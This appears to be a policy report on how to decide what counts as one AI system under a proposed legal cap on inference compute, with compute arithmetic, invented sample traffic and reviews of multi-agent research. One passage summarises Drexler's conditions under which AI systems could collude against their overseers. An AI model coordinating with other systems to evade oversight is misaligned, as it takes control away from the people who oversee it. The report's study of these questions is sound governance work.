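# Choosing what to count as one AI system under a cap on inference compute

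## What an inference cap limits, and why the unit has to be chosen

An inference cap is a legal limit on how many arithmetic operations per second one AI system may perform while it runs. The idea comes from compute governance, the branch of AI policy that regulates AI through the specialised chips it needs, on the reasoning that chips, unlike software, are scarce and countable. The cap is still only a proposal. Lawmakers would have to choose a number, and they would also have to decide what counts as one system, because a single model can run as millions of copies at once for users with no connection to one another.

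### How a model runs

Chatbots and software agents run on neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on billions or trillions of stored numbers called weights. To train a network, a developer repeatedly feeds it data, scores its output and adjusts the weights slightly, until the scores are good. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. It computes each new token from all the text so far, appends it, and starts on the next.

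The weights are a file. An operator, meaning the organisation that runs the model on hardware it owns or rents, can load that file onto as many chips as it can get, and one set of chips can serve many conversations at once. Each running instance is a copy, with its own input and memory of the conversation or job. Information passes between copies only if software carries it. An agent is a copy that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes a series of actions toward a goal. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that the chips needed to train a leading model can then run "millions" of copies of it.

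The measure of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the measure of speed is the FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. To produce one token a model needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight that takes part. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and engineers call that fraction the active parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore spends about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. This rule of thumb leaves out some extra work on very long inputs, but it serves for rough sums. For a group of copies the rate is a product:

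FLOP/s = number of copies × tokens per second per copy × 2 × active parameters

More inference can also improve a model's answers, which is one reason to regulate it. A model can write out long reasoning before it replies, or many copies can attempt the same problem and the operator can keep the best attempt. Ord reports research in which ten times more inference on a task improved performance as much as three to ten times more computing in the main phase of training, though the gains often levelled off after a few further factors of ten. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times the usual inference.

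### The proposed cap and its size

In *Keep the Future Human*, a Future of Life Institute essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by setting two hard limits on computing. The first restricts the total computation behind any model's output, including training, to 10²⁷ FLOP. The second is the inference cap, which starts at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. They are meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful and from operating too quickly. Regulators could adjust both limits, and a model above either one would stay prohibited until an international agreement lifted that limit.

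Companies would have to report models at much lower thresholds, above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in operation. They would first submit good-faith quarterly estimates and later attach cryptographic proof to each output. Aguirre concedes that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

Limits on speed are rare even among proposals. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them specify compute thresholds, but only Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, set a strict limit on processing speed. The limit in *A Narrow Path* is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a tenth of Aguirre's.

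The cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full use. This figure follows from a footnote in *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of Aguirre's essay, which equates the reporting level of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s doing inference, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. The same footnote gives about 100 chips for the reporting level with the newer B200, which puts the cap at about 10,000 B200s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so one system at the cap on H100-class hardware would use about one in 200 of them.

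Chips that generate text seldom reach their rated speed, because fetching weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. An operator will therefore need well over 100,000 chips of the older type to actually perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The rule has to specify whether it limits the operations the hardware could perform or the operations it did perform. It also has to specify the numerical precision, since the same chip performs more operations per second on lower-precision numbers.

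Converting FLOP/s into tokens per second is more useful for choosing a unit. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s is enough for 5 × 10⁸ tokens per second. The table shows the same calculation for the lower thresholds, using the same model.

| Threshold | FLOP/s | Chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at full use | Tokens per second | Chat sessions at 30 tokens/s | Agents at 100 tokens/s |
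|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting level | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 5 million | about 170,000 | 50,000 |
| Limit in *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 50 million | about 1.7 million | 500,000 |
| Inference cap | 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 500 million | about 17 million | 5 million |

One chat session at 30 tokens per second uses 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, well under one per cent of a single chip's capacity. A fast agent uses a few times as much. Even with a model a hundred times larger, it would take 50,000 agents to reach the cap. No single copy comes near the cap, so it can only limit the combined compute of many copies. The rule for which copies to count together therefore determines whom the cap limits.

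### What counts as connected

Aguirre applies the limit to an "AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)". That phrase is clear enough for a model that serves one laboratory on one machine, but much less clear for a chat service with millions of users. The users' sessions are connected in that they all run on the same weights and many share the same chips from one second to the next, but they are also separate, because no text passes from one user's session to another's.

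The essay's other formulations differ on what the cap applies to. Its list of key provisions limits the compute rate of "AI model outputs", while its table of risk tiers prohibits "any model" that exceeds 10²⁰ FLOP/s in inference. An appendix defines the rate by tracing the computations behind each output. For a single network in steady use, it offers a shortcut, using the speed of the cluster of chips that runs the network.

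Suppose an operator serves 20 million chat sessions from one model with 100 billion active parameters. If the cap applies to each stream of output, each session uses 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s and the operator can never break the limit. If it applies to the whole model, the service uses 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s and is illegal. If it applies to each cluster, legality depends on where the operator put its chips. Three sites that each carry a third of the traffic would each run at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and all three would be legal. Splitting the work this way is not difficult. Ord notes that inference spreads across locations much more easily than training, which benefits from having its chips in one data centre.

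Aguirre's essay leaves the detailed accounting to a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its main target is a runaway superintelligence, and exactly what counts as part of a chat service hardly matters for that. But a statute has to settle what counts as one system. If it adds up the compute of every copy of a model, it prohibits a service for having too many users. If it treats each copy as its own system, a million agents working on one project count as a million small systems, and the cap doesn't stop them.

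### Existing thresholds attach to training

Current law does not supply a unit for an inference cap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares three compute regimes and marks each as "Silent" on inference. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Britain's frontier-AI code is voluntary and uses comparable benchmarks. Ord adds California's SB 53, which also uses 10²⁶ FLOP of training. The one exception Ord mentions is the code of practice under the EU Act, which requires developers to take inference compute into account but does not limit it.

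A training run is an easy unit for the law to use because it has a beginning and an end and produces one set of weights to which obligations can attach. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an earlier version of the same report, explains that extending the thresholds to inference is awkward because the present ones pick out dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how somebody uses the object. The same model can be harmless in one deployment and exceed the threshold in another.

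The revoked US order contained a speed threshold equal to the proposed cap. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud companies had to report clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. But that rule counted machines, and an inspector can find the edge of a cluster by following the cables, whatever software is running on it.

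Newer bills come closer to inference without capping it. Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The state's emergency services office would review the limit every quarter. Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended a similar power the previous month, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Some coverage, including CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, calls the bill's provisions "speed limits", meaning limits on the speed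 of AI development.

The California bill would limit a developer's share of computing, which makes it unnecessary to decide where one AI system ends and the next begins. But regulators would still have to decide which runs count as self-improvement and which as ordinary engineering. Agents that write and test code for the next model are doing inference, so the bill would restrict at least some inference.

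The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act, as Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* describes it, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models, and would require developers to keep the technical means to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". An order to throttle would reduce inference, but only in an emergency and by no fixed amount. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic classes models as frontier systems if their training exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. None of these measures sets a standing limit on the FLOP/s of a running system, so none had to define what counts as one system.

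### Five candidate units and a sample provider

A counting unit is the thing whose inference compute the regulator adds up and compares with the cap. There are five serious candidates.

- Operator: all the inference that one organisation runs on hardware it owns or rents.
- Shared model weights: all the copies that run on identical weights, whoever uses them.
- Customer account: all the inference that an operator bills to, or limits under, one identity.
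- Task: all the runs that serve the same job or goal, whoever starts them.
- Coordinating agent: an agent that starts other agents or assigns them work, together with all the agents under it.

The differences are easiest to see with a fixed set of figures. The sample provider below and its traffic are invented. The provider runs two models, M and N, which have different weights but both use 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Each stream runs at a steady rate.

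| Stream (invented figures) | Copies running at once | Tokens/s per copy | Model | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. Public chat service | 15 million sessions | 30 | M | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| b. Coding app that buys access through one customer account and serves 500,000 developers | 500,000 | 100 | M | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| c. The provider's own research project, under one coordinating agent | 1 million agents | 100 | half on M, half on N | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
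| d. An outside project spread over 20,000 accounts with 10 agents each, and no coordinating agent | 200,000 agents | 250 | M | 1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | 16.7 million | | | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

Each figure in the last column comes from the product given earlier. For the chat service, 15 million sessions at 30 tokens per second make 4.5 × 10⁸ tokens per second. At 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, that is 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

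Each stream has a feature that at least one of the units handles badly. The coding app looks like a single customer to the provider, but half a million developers use it to work on unrelated programs. The research project is one effort that runs on two sets of weights. The outside project is also one effort, but its agents run under thousands of separate accounts and no agent directs the rest.

The provider as a whole runs 30 per cent over the cap, although no single stream reaches it. Without the chat in stream a, the total falls to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, well inside the limit. The agents in streams c and d, which work toward common goals, together use 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than a quarter of the provider's total.

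## Setting the test a counting unit must pass

The sample provider's traffic came with a description of each stream, so it was obvious that the research agents worked together and the chat users did not. A regulator has to work this out from records such as token counts, invoices and lists of chips. The test for a good counting unit has two parts. The first concerns collective agency, the capacity of many copies to pursue a goal together and achieve what none could alone. A good unit puts copies that act together under one total and leaves out unrelated copies. The second part concerns administration. Officials must be able to count the unit at a reasonable cost, and operators must not be able to rearrange it quickly.

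### When a group is an agent

Philosophers first worked on this question for firms, courts and states. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) sets three conditions for an agent: it must have beliefs, which represent how things are; it must have goals, which represent how it would like things to be; and it must be able to act on its goals in light of its beliefs. List argues that a firm meets these conditions, because economists cannot explain what firms do without treating them as having goals. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not meet them. Cooperation does not make a group an agent either. When workers strike or villagers provide a public good together, the agents are still the individuals, even if they share an intention and bring about a joint effect.

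List developed this account with Philip Pettit in the book *Group Agency* (2011). According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's basic way to form a group agent is for individuals to jointly intend to form a group around a shared goal. The group then needs a procedure for turning its members' views into its own, and the result can differ from what most members think. Suppose three members vote on two claims. The first member accepts both, the second accepts only claim one and the third only claim two. Each claim wins two votes to one, so a group that votes claim by claim accepts both, although only one member does. The reviewer objects that some individuals still choose the procedure, which limits the group's independence.

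Both points apply to AI agents. An inspector who examines each copy separately may not learn what the group will do, and the procedure that joins the copies is usually software that somebody wrote.

A legal cap can use a looser standard than List's. A million agents searching the same software for security flaws could do great damage even if they were only cooperating, like the villagers, and the group had no beliefs of its own. The test here therefore requires joint action toward a common goal, whether or not the group has a mind.

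### How readily copies act together

A group of AI systems need not act as one agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticised picturing advanced AI as a single mind with aims of its own. The essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) reprints a section of that report on when AI systems could collude against the people who oversee them. Collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, meet repeatedly and can see each other's actions. It is also easier when the plan can survive a few defectors and all the systems know the circumstances. Large numbers, different histories and objectives, narrow channels and one-off decisions make collusion harder. Drexler argues that designers have practical reasons to choose the conditions that hinder collusion anyway, since varied critics catch more errors.

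One reply is that very capable systems with something to gain from cooperating would find a way around such obstacles. Another is that copies of the same model may have no reason to betray one another. Drexler's list supports the second reply, because it includes similarity among the things that make collusion easier. How far identical copies choose alike is a question for experiments, which the section on counting by shared model weights covers.

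In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect groups of agents to hold together more readily. They describe a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that together can do any task people routinely do, though no member has that ability alone. In their example, one agent finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis and a coordinating agent writes the report. They note that software agents can exchange information very fast and may be copies of one model, which reduces conflict within the group. A coordinating agent could also deal with every member directly, without layers of management. They think a patchwork could even form without a coordinator.

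Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two consider different cases. Drexler is concerned with secret collusion between systems that their designers have tried to keep apart, whereas Tomašev and colleagues are mostly concerned with cooperation that firms set up or pay for. The second case matters more for an inference cap, since businesses have commercial reasons to build large groups of cooperating agents. But the two do disagree about the effect of adding more agents. Drexler expects it to make collusion harder, while Tomašev and colleagues suggest that, with enough compute, collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and the density of their contacts.

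Tomašev and colleagues also differ from List on whether a group needs a common goal. They allow for capabilities that arise in a market, where each agent pursues its own ends and prices coordinate what the agents do. A cap that treated trade as a connection would soon have to count every agent that buys a service from another as part of one system. The test therefore still requires a common goal, which means it will miss any dangerous capability that a market of agents might produce.

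Four observable signs follow from these accounts.

- Common goal: the copies' actions make more sense as steps toward one result than as separate jobs.
- Exchange of information: what one copy finds changes what another does.
- Division of labour: copies take different parts of the work, and the parts fit together.
- Joint results: the group regularly completes work that no member could complete alone.

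The last comes from Tomašev and colleagues, who propose watching for tasks that only the group can solve and for stable clusters in the record of which agents contact which.

In the sample provider's traffic, the chat service in stream a shows none of the four signs. The coding app in stream b may show them, but only within one developer's project. The research project in stream c has a common goal and a coordinating agent that divides the work and passes results along. The outside project in stream d also has a common goal, but its agents are in different accounts and would have to exchange results somewhere the provider may not see, such as a shared file store.

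### Measuring coordination directly

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether a set of agents forms a unit by having them play a guessing game. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk to each other, did not know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the group does better when its members settle into different roles.

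Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first set gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The measurements look for synergy, meaning information that the members carry jointly but not singly. Toss three coins and ask whether the number of heads is odd. One coin tells you nothing about the answer, and neither do two, but all three settle it. One of Riedl's scores applies this idea to the group's error over time:

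S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's total error, Xₖ is how far agent k's guess lies from an equal share of the target, and t is the round. I(A ; B) is the mutual information of A and B, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A positive score means that the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when the information from each is added up. The score can miss synergy when the guesses contain much of the same information, because the sum counts that information several times.

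About 3.5 per cent of single groups passed the test for synergy at the 5 per cent significance level, which is no more than chance would produce. The case for synergy rests on the joint test across groups, which was overwhelmingly significant under all three sets of instructions. Another measure, how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the group's next error, separated the conditions more sharply. It was near zero with the plain rules and with personas, but clearly positive when agents were instructed to consider the others.

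Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so better coordination did not clearly bring more wins. Synergy predicted success only when the agents' information also overlapped, which Riedl interprets as a sign that they were aligned on the goal. In earlier runs with groups of three to fifteen, each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8 per cent. This fits Drexler's view of numbers better than that of Tomašev and colleagues, at least for agents that cannot talk to each other.

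Riedl studied one artificial game and did not test whether the group beat a single agent, but the results are still useful for drafting a cap. A change of instructions turned copies of the same model from a loose set into a coordinated one, so an inspector can't tell from the weights or the number of copies whether a group exists. The agents also coordinated without sending each other messages, so an inspector who only mapped messages between them would have missed the group. Exchange of information therefore has to include feedback that all the copies receive from a common source.

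### Where pooled compute helps

Controlled comparisons show that whether a group of agents outperforms a single agent depends on the work, so a large pool of cooperating copies is not necessarily more dangerous than its parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a last step joined their outputs. In centralised teams a coordinating agent directed the others, in decentralised teams all the agents conferred, and hybrid teams did both. The researchers gave every design the same tools and instructions and matched the maximum total number of working steps, so a single agent got more steps than each member of a team.

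| Type of work | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | about +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | about −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | about −11% (independent) |
| System administration by command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
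| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Step-by-step planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average over all teams and tasks was −0.3 per cent, but results differed widely between tasks. Financial analysis splits well because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations. Making an object in Minecraft takes a short series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. Teams working on that task assigned pointless jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

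Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. That figure should not go into a statute. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the effect behind it is not statistically significant under a stricter correction, and that Kim and colleagues offer it as a practical rule for choosing a design. Their teams also had at most four agents, far fewer than the 5 million fast agents that would fit under the proposed cap.

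Matching compute is difficult, and loose matching makes teams look better than they are. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams equal numbers of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents did as well as teams or better. They argue from theory that passing information along cannot add to it, so an agent that makes full use of everything it has read should lose nothing by working alone. Teams catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long input, or when the team uses more compute.

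Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies for the same problem. Many compare a team that has made many calls with one quick answer from one model. A fairer comparison draws several separate answers from the model and takes a vote. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat the single quick answer, it lost that advantage against the vote. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than voting or otherwise matched baselines. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average does not describe the whole literature. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite on a broad knowledge and reasoning test, where two team methods beat voting by 1.3 and 2.7 points at comparable compute.

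According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can raise accuracy when the agents hold different evidence, when an outside check tells good changes from bad ones, or when different models make different mistakes. Holding different evidence does not guarantee success. In one experiment, five copies of a small Llama model each saw only some of the clues to a four-way choice. After debating, they got 18 per cent right, which was better than a vote among separate copies but worse than guessing. One copy with all the clues got 92.5 per cent. In just 6 per cent of cases, every copy mentioned all the clues that it alone had been given.

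Pooling far more compute in one system can be useful when there is a reliable way to check the work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs together with proofs of their correctness, split the proofs into smaller goals and share their progress. With GPT-5, up to about 1,200 model calls, adding calls to one such system was better than starting a second, separate one. For an agent working in sequence, the limit was about 22 calls. Searching a large body of software for security flaws is similar because the code can be divided into parts and a trial run shows whether an attack works.

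These comparisons mostly hold total compute fixed and put less emphasis on how long the work takes, but the cap limits computing speed. A team that is no better than one agent for the same total compute may still finish in an hour what would take that agent weeks. A regulator therefore has a reason to add up a team's compute even where teams show no advantage in accuracy. The total FLOP/s measures how fast the team can work, but it is a poor guide to the quality of that work.

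### What makes a unit practical

A unit that tracks collective agency perfectly is still useless if nobody can count it. Five things decide whether officials can.

*Existing records.* Operators already meter tokens to bill customers, who will complain if they are overcharged. Records that operators create only for the regulator lack this check. A fuller log might contain the measures in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's protocol: thinking tokens, total tokens, cost, elapsed time, number of separate attempts and number of calls to outside tools.

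*Privacy.* All of those measures are counts, so an official can read them without seeing what anyone wrote. The signs of collective agency are harder to detect without reading the text. Records of which agents started or contacted others can show that they exchanged information and divided some of the labour, if the contact goes through the operator's own software. A common goal usually appears only in the text of the instructions. To establish joint results, someone has to know the task and test whether one agent could have done it.

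*Stability.* A rate per second can be measured only for a group that lasts long enough. Agents may start, hand over their work and stop within minutes, while a company or a file of weights can stay the same for months. If membership keeps changing, the rule has to set an averaging period and define who belongs to the group during it. Otherwise an operator and an inspector could both count the same traffic honestly and reach different totals.

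Any cap gives people above it a reason to divide one unit into two. They will do it if it only takes paperwork. If they have to stop their agents from sharing information, they may lose much of the benefit of using a group. In the web-search tests by Kim and colleagues, teams whose agents conferred did 9 per cent better than a single agent, and teams whose agents worked separately did 35 per cent worse. In financial analysis, separate agents kept most of the benefit, so people could evade the cap with little loss on work that divides easily, even if agents that communicate were counted as one unit.

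The measure for harmless users is the share of the counted FLOP/s that comes from people outside any cooperating group. Suppose a regulator counted by building, and one building held both the sample provider's chat service and its research project. The total would be 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is over the cap, and the chat users would account for 82 per cent of it. The operator could comply by cutting off some of the chat users, without changing the research project.

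### The scoring sheet

Each unit gets a mark of good, fair or poor on each of nine questions. For each of the four signs of collective agency, a unit gets a good mark if copies inside it usually show the sign together and copies that show the sign together usually fall inside one unit. It gets a fair mark if only one of these conditions holds. The table gives the standards for the practical questions.

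| Question | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Existing records | Operators already keep them for their own purposes | Operators would have to build a new system |
| Privacy | Counts and contact records are enough | Officials must read users' text |
| Stability | Membership lasts for months | Membership changes within minutes |
| Cost of splitting | Splitting destroys much of the group's ability | Splitting takes only paperwork or a new login |
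| Harmless users | They supply little of the counted compute | They supply most of it |

Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because easy record-keeping cannot make up for counting the wrong copies. This report uses the same sheet for each of the five units and for the later test on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

| Question | Operator | Shared weights | Customer account | Task | Coordinating agent |
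|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective agency** | | | | | |
| Common goal | | | | | |
| Exchange of information | | | | | |
| Division of labour | | | | | |
| Joint results | | | | | |
| **Administrability** | | | | | |
| Existing records | | | | | |
| Privacy | | | | | |
| Stability | | | | | |
| Cost of splitting | | | | | |
| Harmless users | | | | | |

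## Counting by operator

Every copy of a model runs on chips that some organisation owns or rents. A regulator can therefore use an operator's hardware to make a first estimate of how much inference is going on, without looking at customer lists or text.

### From chips to FLOP/s

An operator's inference total is a product of four numbers:

inference FLOP/s = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × share of the work that is inference

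An operator can count its chips from its purchase orders and rental contracts. Outsiders have to estimate the number, usually from electricity. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, starts with OpenAI's own figure of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes this most likely means the power OpenAI's computing equipment can draw, divides it among Nvidia's chip types in proportion to recent sales, and converts the result into H100 equivalents. The assumed mix affects the estimate because a newer GB200 draws about 1.4 times the power of an H100 but does 2.5 times the arithmetic. The estimate is 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental price of chips gives a separate estimate of 1.64 million.

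The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The main figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. It would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI lists several possible reasons for the difference, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. A regulator should not have to guess between such figures, and a statute can require operators to declare their chips by type. Operators need to state the type because about half of Anthropic's power may go to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, each of which does about two-thirds as much arithmetic as an H100.

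Numerical precision makes a large difference to the count. Epoch AI rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about twice the 10¹⁵ in Aguirre's conversion. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s by Epoch's figure, which is 34 times the proposed cap, or 1.7 × 10²¹ by Aguirre's, which is 17 times the cap.

Chips also sit idle for part of the day, and even busy ones seldom reach their peak. Suppose OpenAI's chips are busy 80 per cent of the time and run at a quarter of their peak when busy (both figures are invented). The fleet then performs 20 per cent of the arithmetic it could. If half of that is inference, the company's total, using the 8-bit figure, is 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, more than three times the cap. To comply, OpenAI would have to use less than 3 per cent of its peak capacity for inference.

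The split between training and inference is the hardest number to establish. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, a model writes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the attempts is technically inference, even though it happens during a training run. A laboratory's agents may also write code for the next model on the same chips that train it an hour later. If the law lets operators sort this work by purpose, they can classify most of their internal inference as training. It would be safer for the law to count any run in which a model produces tokens as inference, whatever the tokens are for.

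Inspectors can also use chip counts to check an operator's other records. At 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, the sample provider needs about 520,000 busy H100s for its 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If inspectors found 800,000 H100s running inference while the token logs accounted for only 520,000, about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of inference would be missing from the logs.

### Developer, host and app builder

Up to three companies can have a claim to be the operator of one copy. The developer trained the model, the host owns the machines, and the app builder writes the instructions, sells the product and decides when agents start, often without owning any chips. Defining the operator as the company that runs the model on hardware it owns or rents usually identifies one of them, but a company's role can differ from one building to the next.

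OpenAI, for example, owns almost none of its chips and rents them from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so OpenAI is the operator of those machines. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models from machines that Microsoft itself operates. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's published power figures probably leave out this second group, which could be as large as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet of 1.74 million H100 equivalents, or 435,000. If these also run at a fifth of their peak performance and do only inference, they use 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the part of the total that depends on the definition could exceed the cap by itself.

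Epoch AI's estimates follow each company's accounts. Anthropic's models also run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services, but Anthropic pays for that computing and books all of the revenue, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total, at roughly 10 per cent of the company's compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the computing behind Microsoft's service and booked only 20 per cent of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves that computing out of OpenAI's total. This method is reasonable for estimating the size of a business, but using it for a cap would be a mistake because companies could change the total counted under the cap by rewriting a contract. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote theirs in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives a share of this revenue.

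Control is a better basis for counting, because the party that can start, slow and stop the copies is the one that can obey a cap. Epoch AI observes that a developer may be unable to move computing on a partner's service to its own research. On Microsoft's own service, Microsoft controls the copies.

The table applies the possible definitions to the sample provider. In this example, the provider developed both of its models and rents half of its chips from each of two cloud companies, A and B. A third cloud company, C, runs model M for its own customers at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The table leaves out other traffic on the three clouds.

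| Who counts as the operator | Totals, in FLOP/s | Over the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of the model | Provider: 1.6 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Whoever controls the copies | Provider: 1.3 × 10²⁰; C: 3 × 10¹⁹ | Provider only |
| The owner of the chips | A and B: 6.5 × 10¹⁹ each; C: 3 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| The app builder (coding app only) | Coding firm: 1 × 10¹⁹ | No |

The ownership definition lets the provider avoid the cap by renting machines from two owners, although the provider still directs every copy. The developer definition instead holds the provider responsible for the copies on C's machines, even though it cannot slow those copies down.

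Counting by operator is also difficult for large technology companies, because they run many neural networks that have nothing to do with chatbots or agents. Epoch AI tries to separate the chips that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use for frontier work from those that select advertisements, but acknowledges that the separation is imperfect. A cap on all of Meta's inference would include the compute its networks use to rank advertisements.

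### How a law in force counts by company

A US export rule already deals with several of these questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule concerns Chinese companies that rent advanced AI chips in data centres outside China. The bureau had held since 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule closes much of that gap. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's aim as preventing companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on shipping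 chips. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.

The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. US officials calculate a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 gets about 15,800 whether they use its 8-bit speed or its 16-bit speed, which is half as high. TPP therefore removes most of the ambiguity about precision, and an inference cap could use it too. The threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s, or to 2,500 chips that only just meet the US definition of an advanced AI chip, according to *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The proposed inference cap corresponds to 100,000 H100s, more than a hundred times as many.

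TPP measures what chips can do, so officials do not need to know how heavily the chips are used. They also do not need to separate training from inference, because the bureau is concerned with computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models.

The rule identifies users by their headquarters. It covers computing power that a data centre provides to or for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. 日本時事新聞 reports that use by a customer from elsewhere also counts as the Chinese company's if the customer trains or supplies a model for that company and the exporter knows it.

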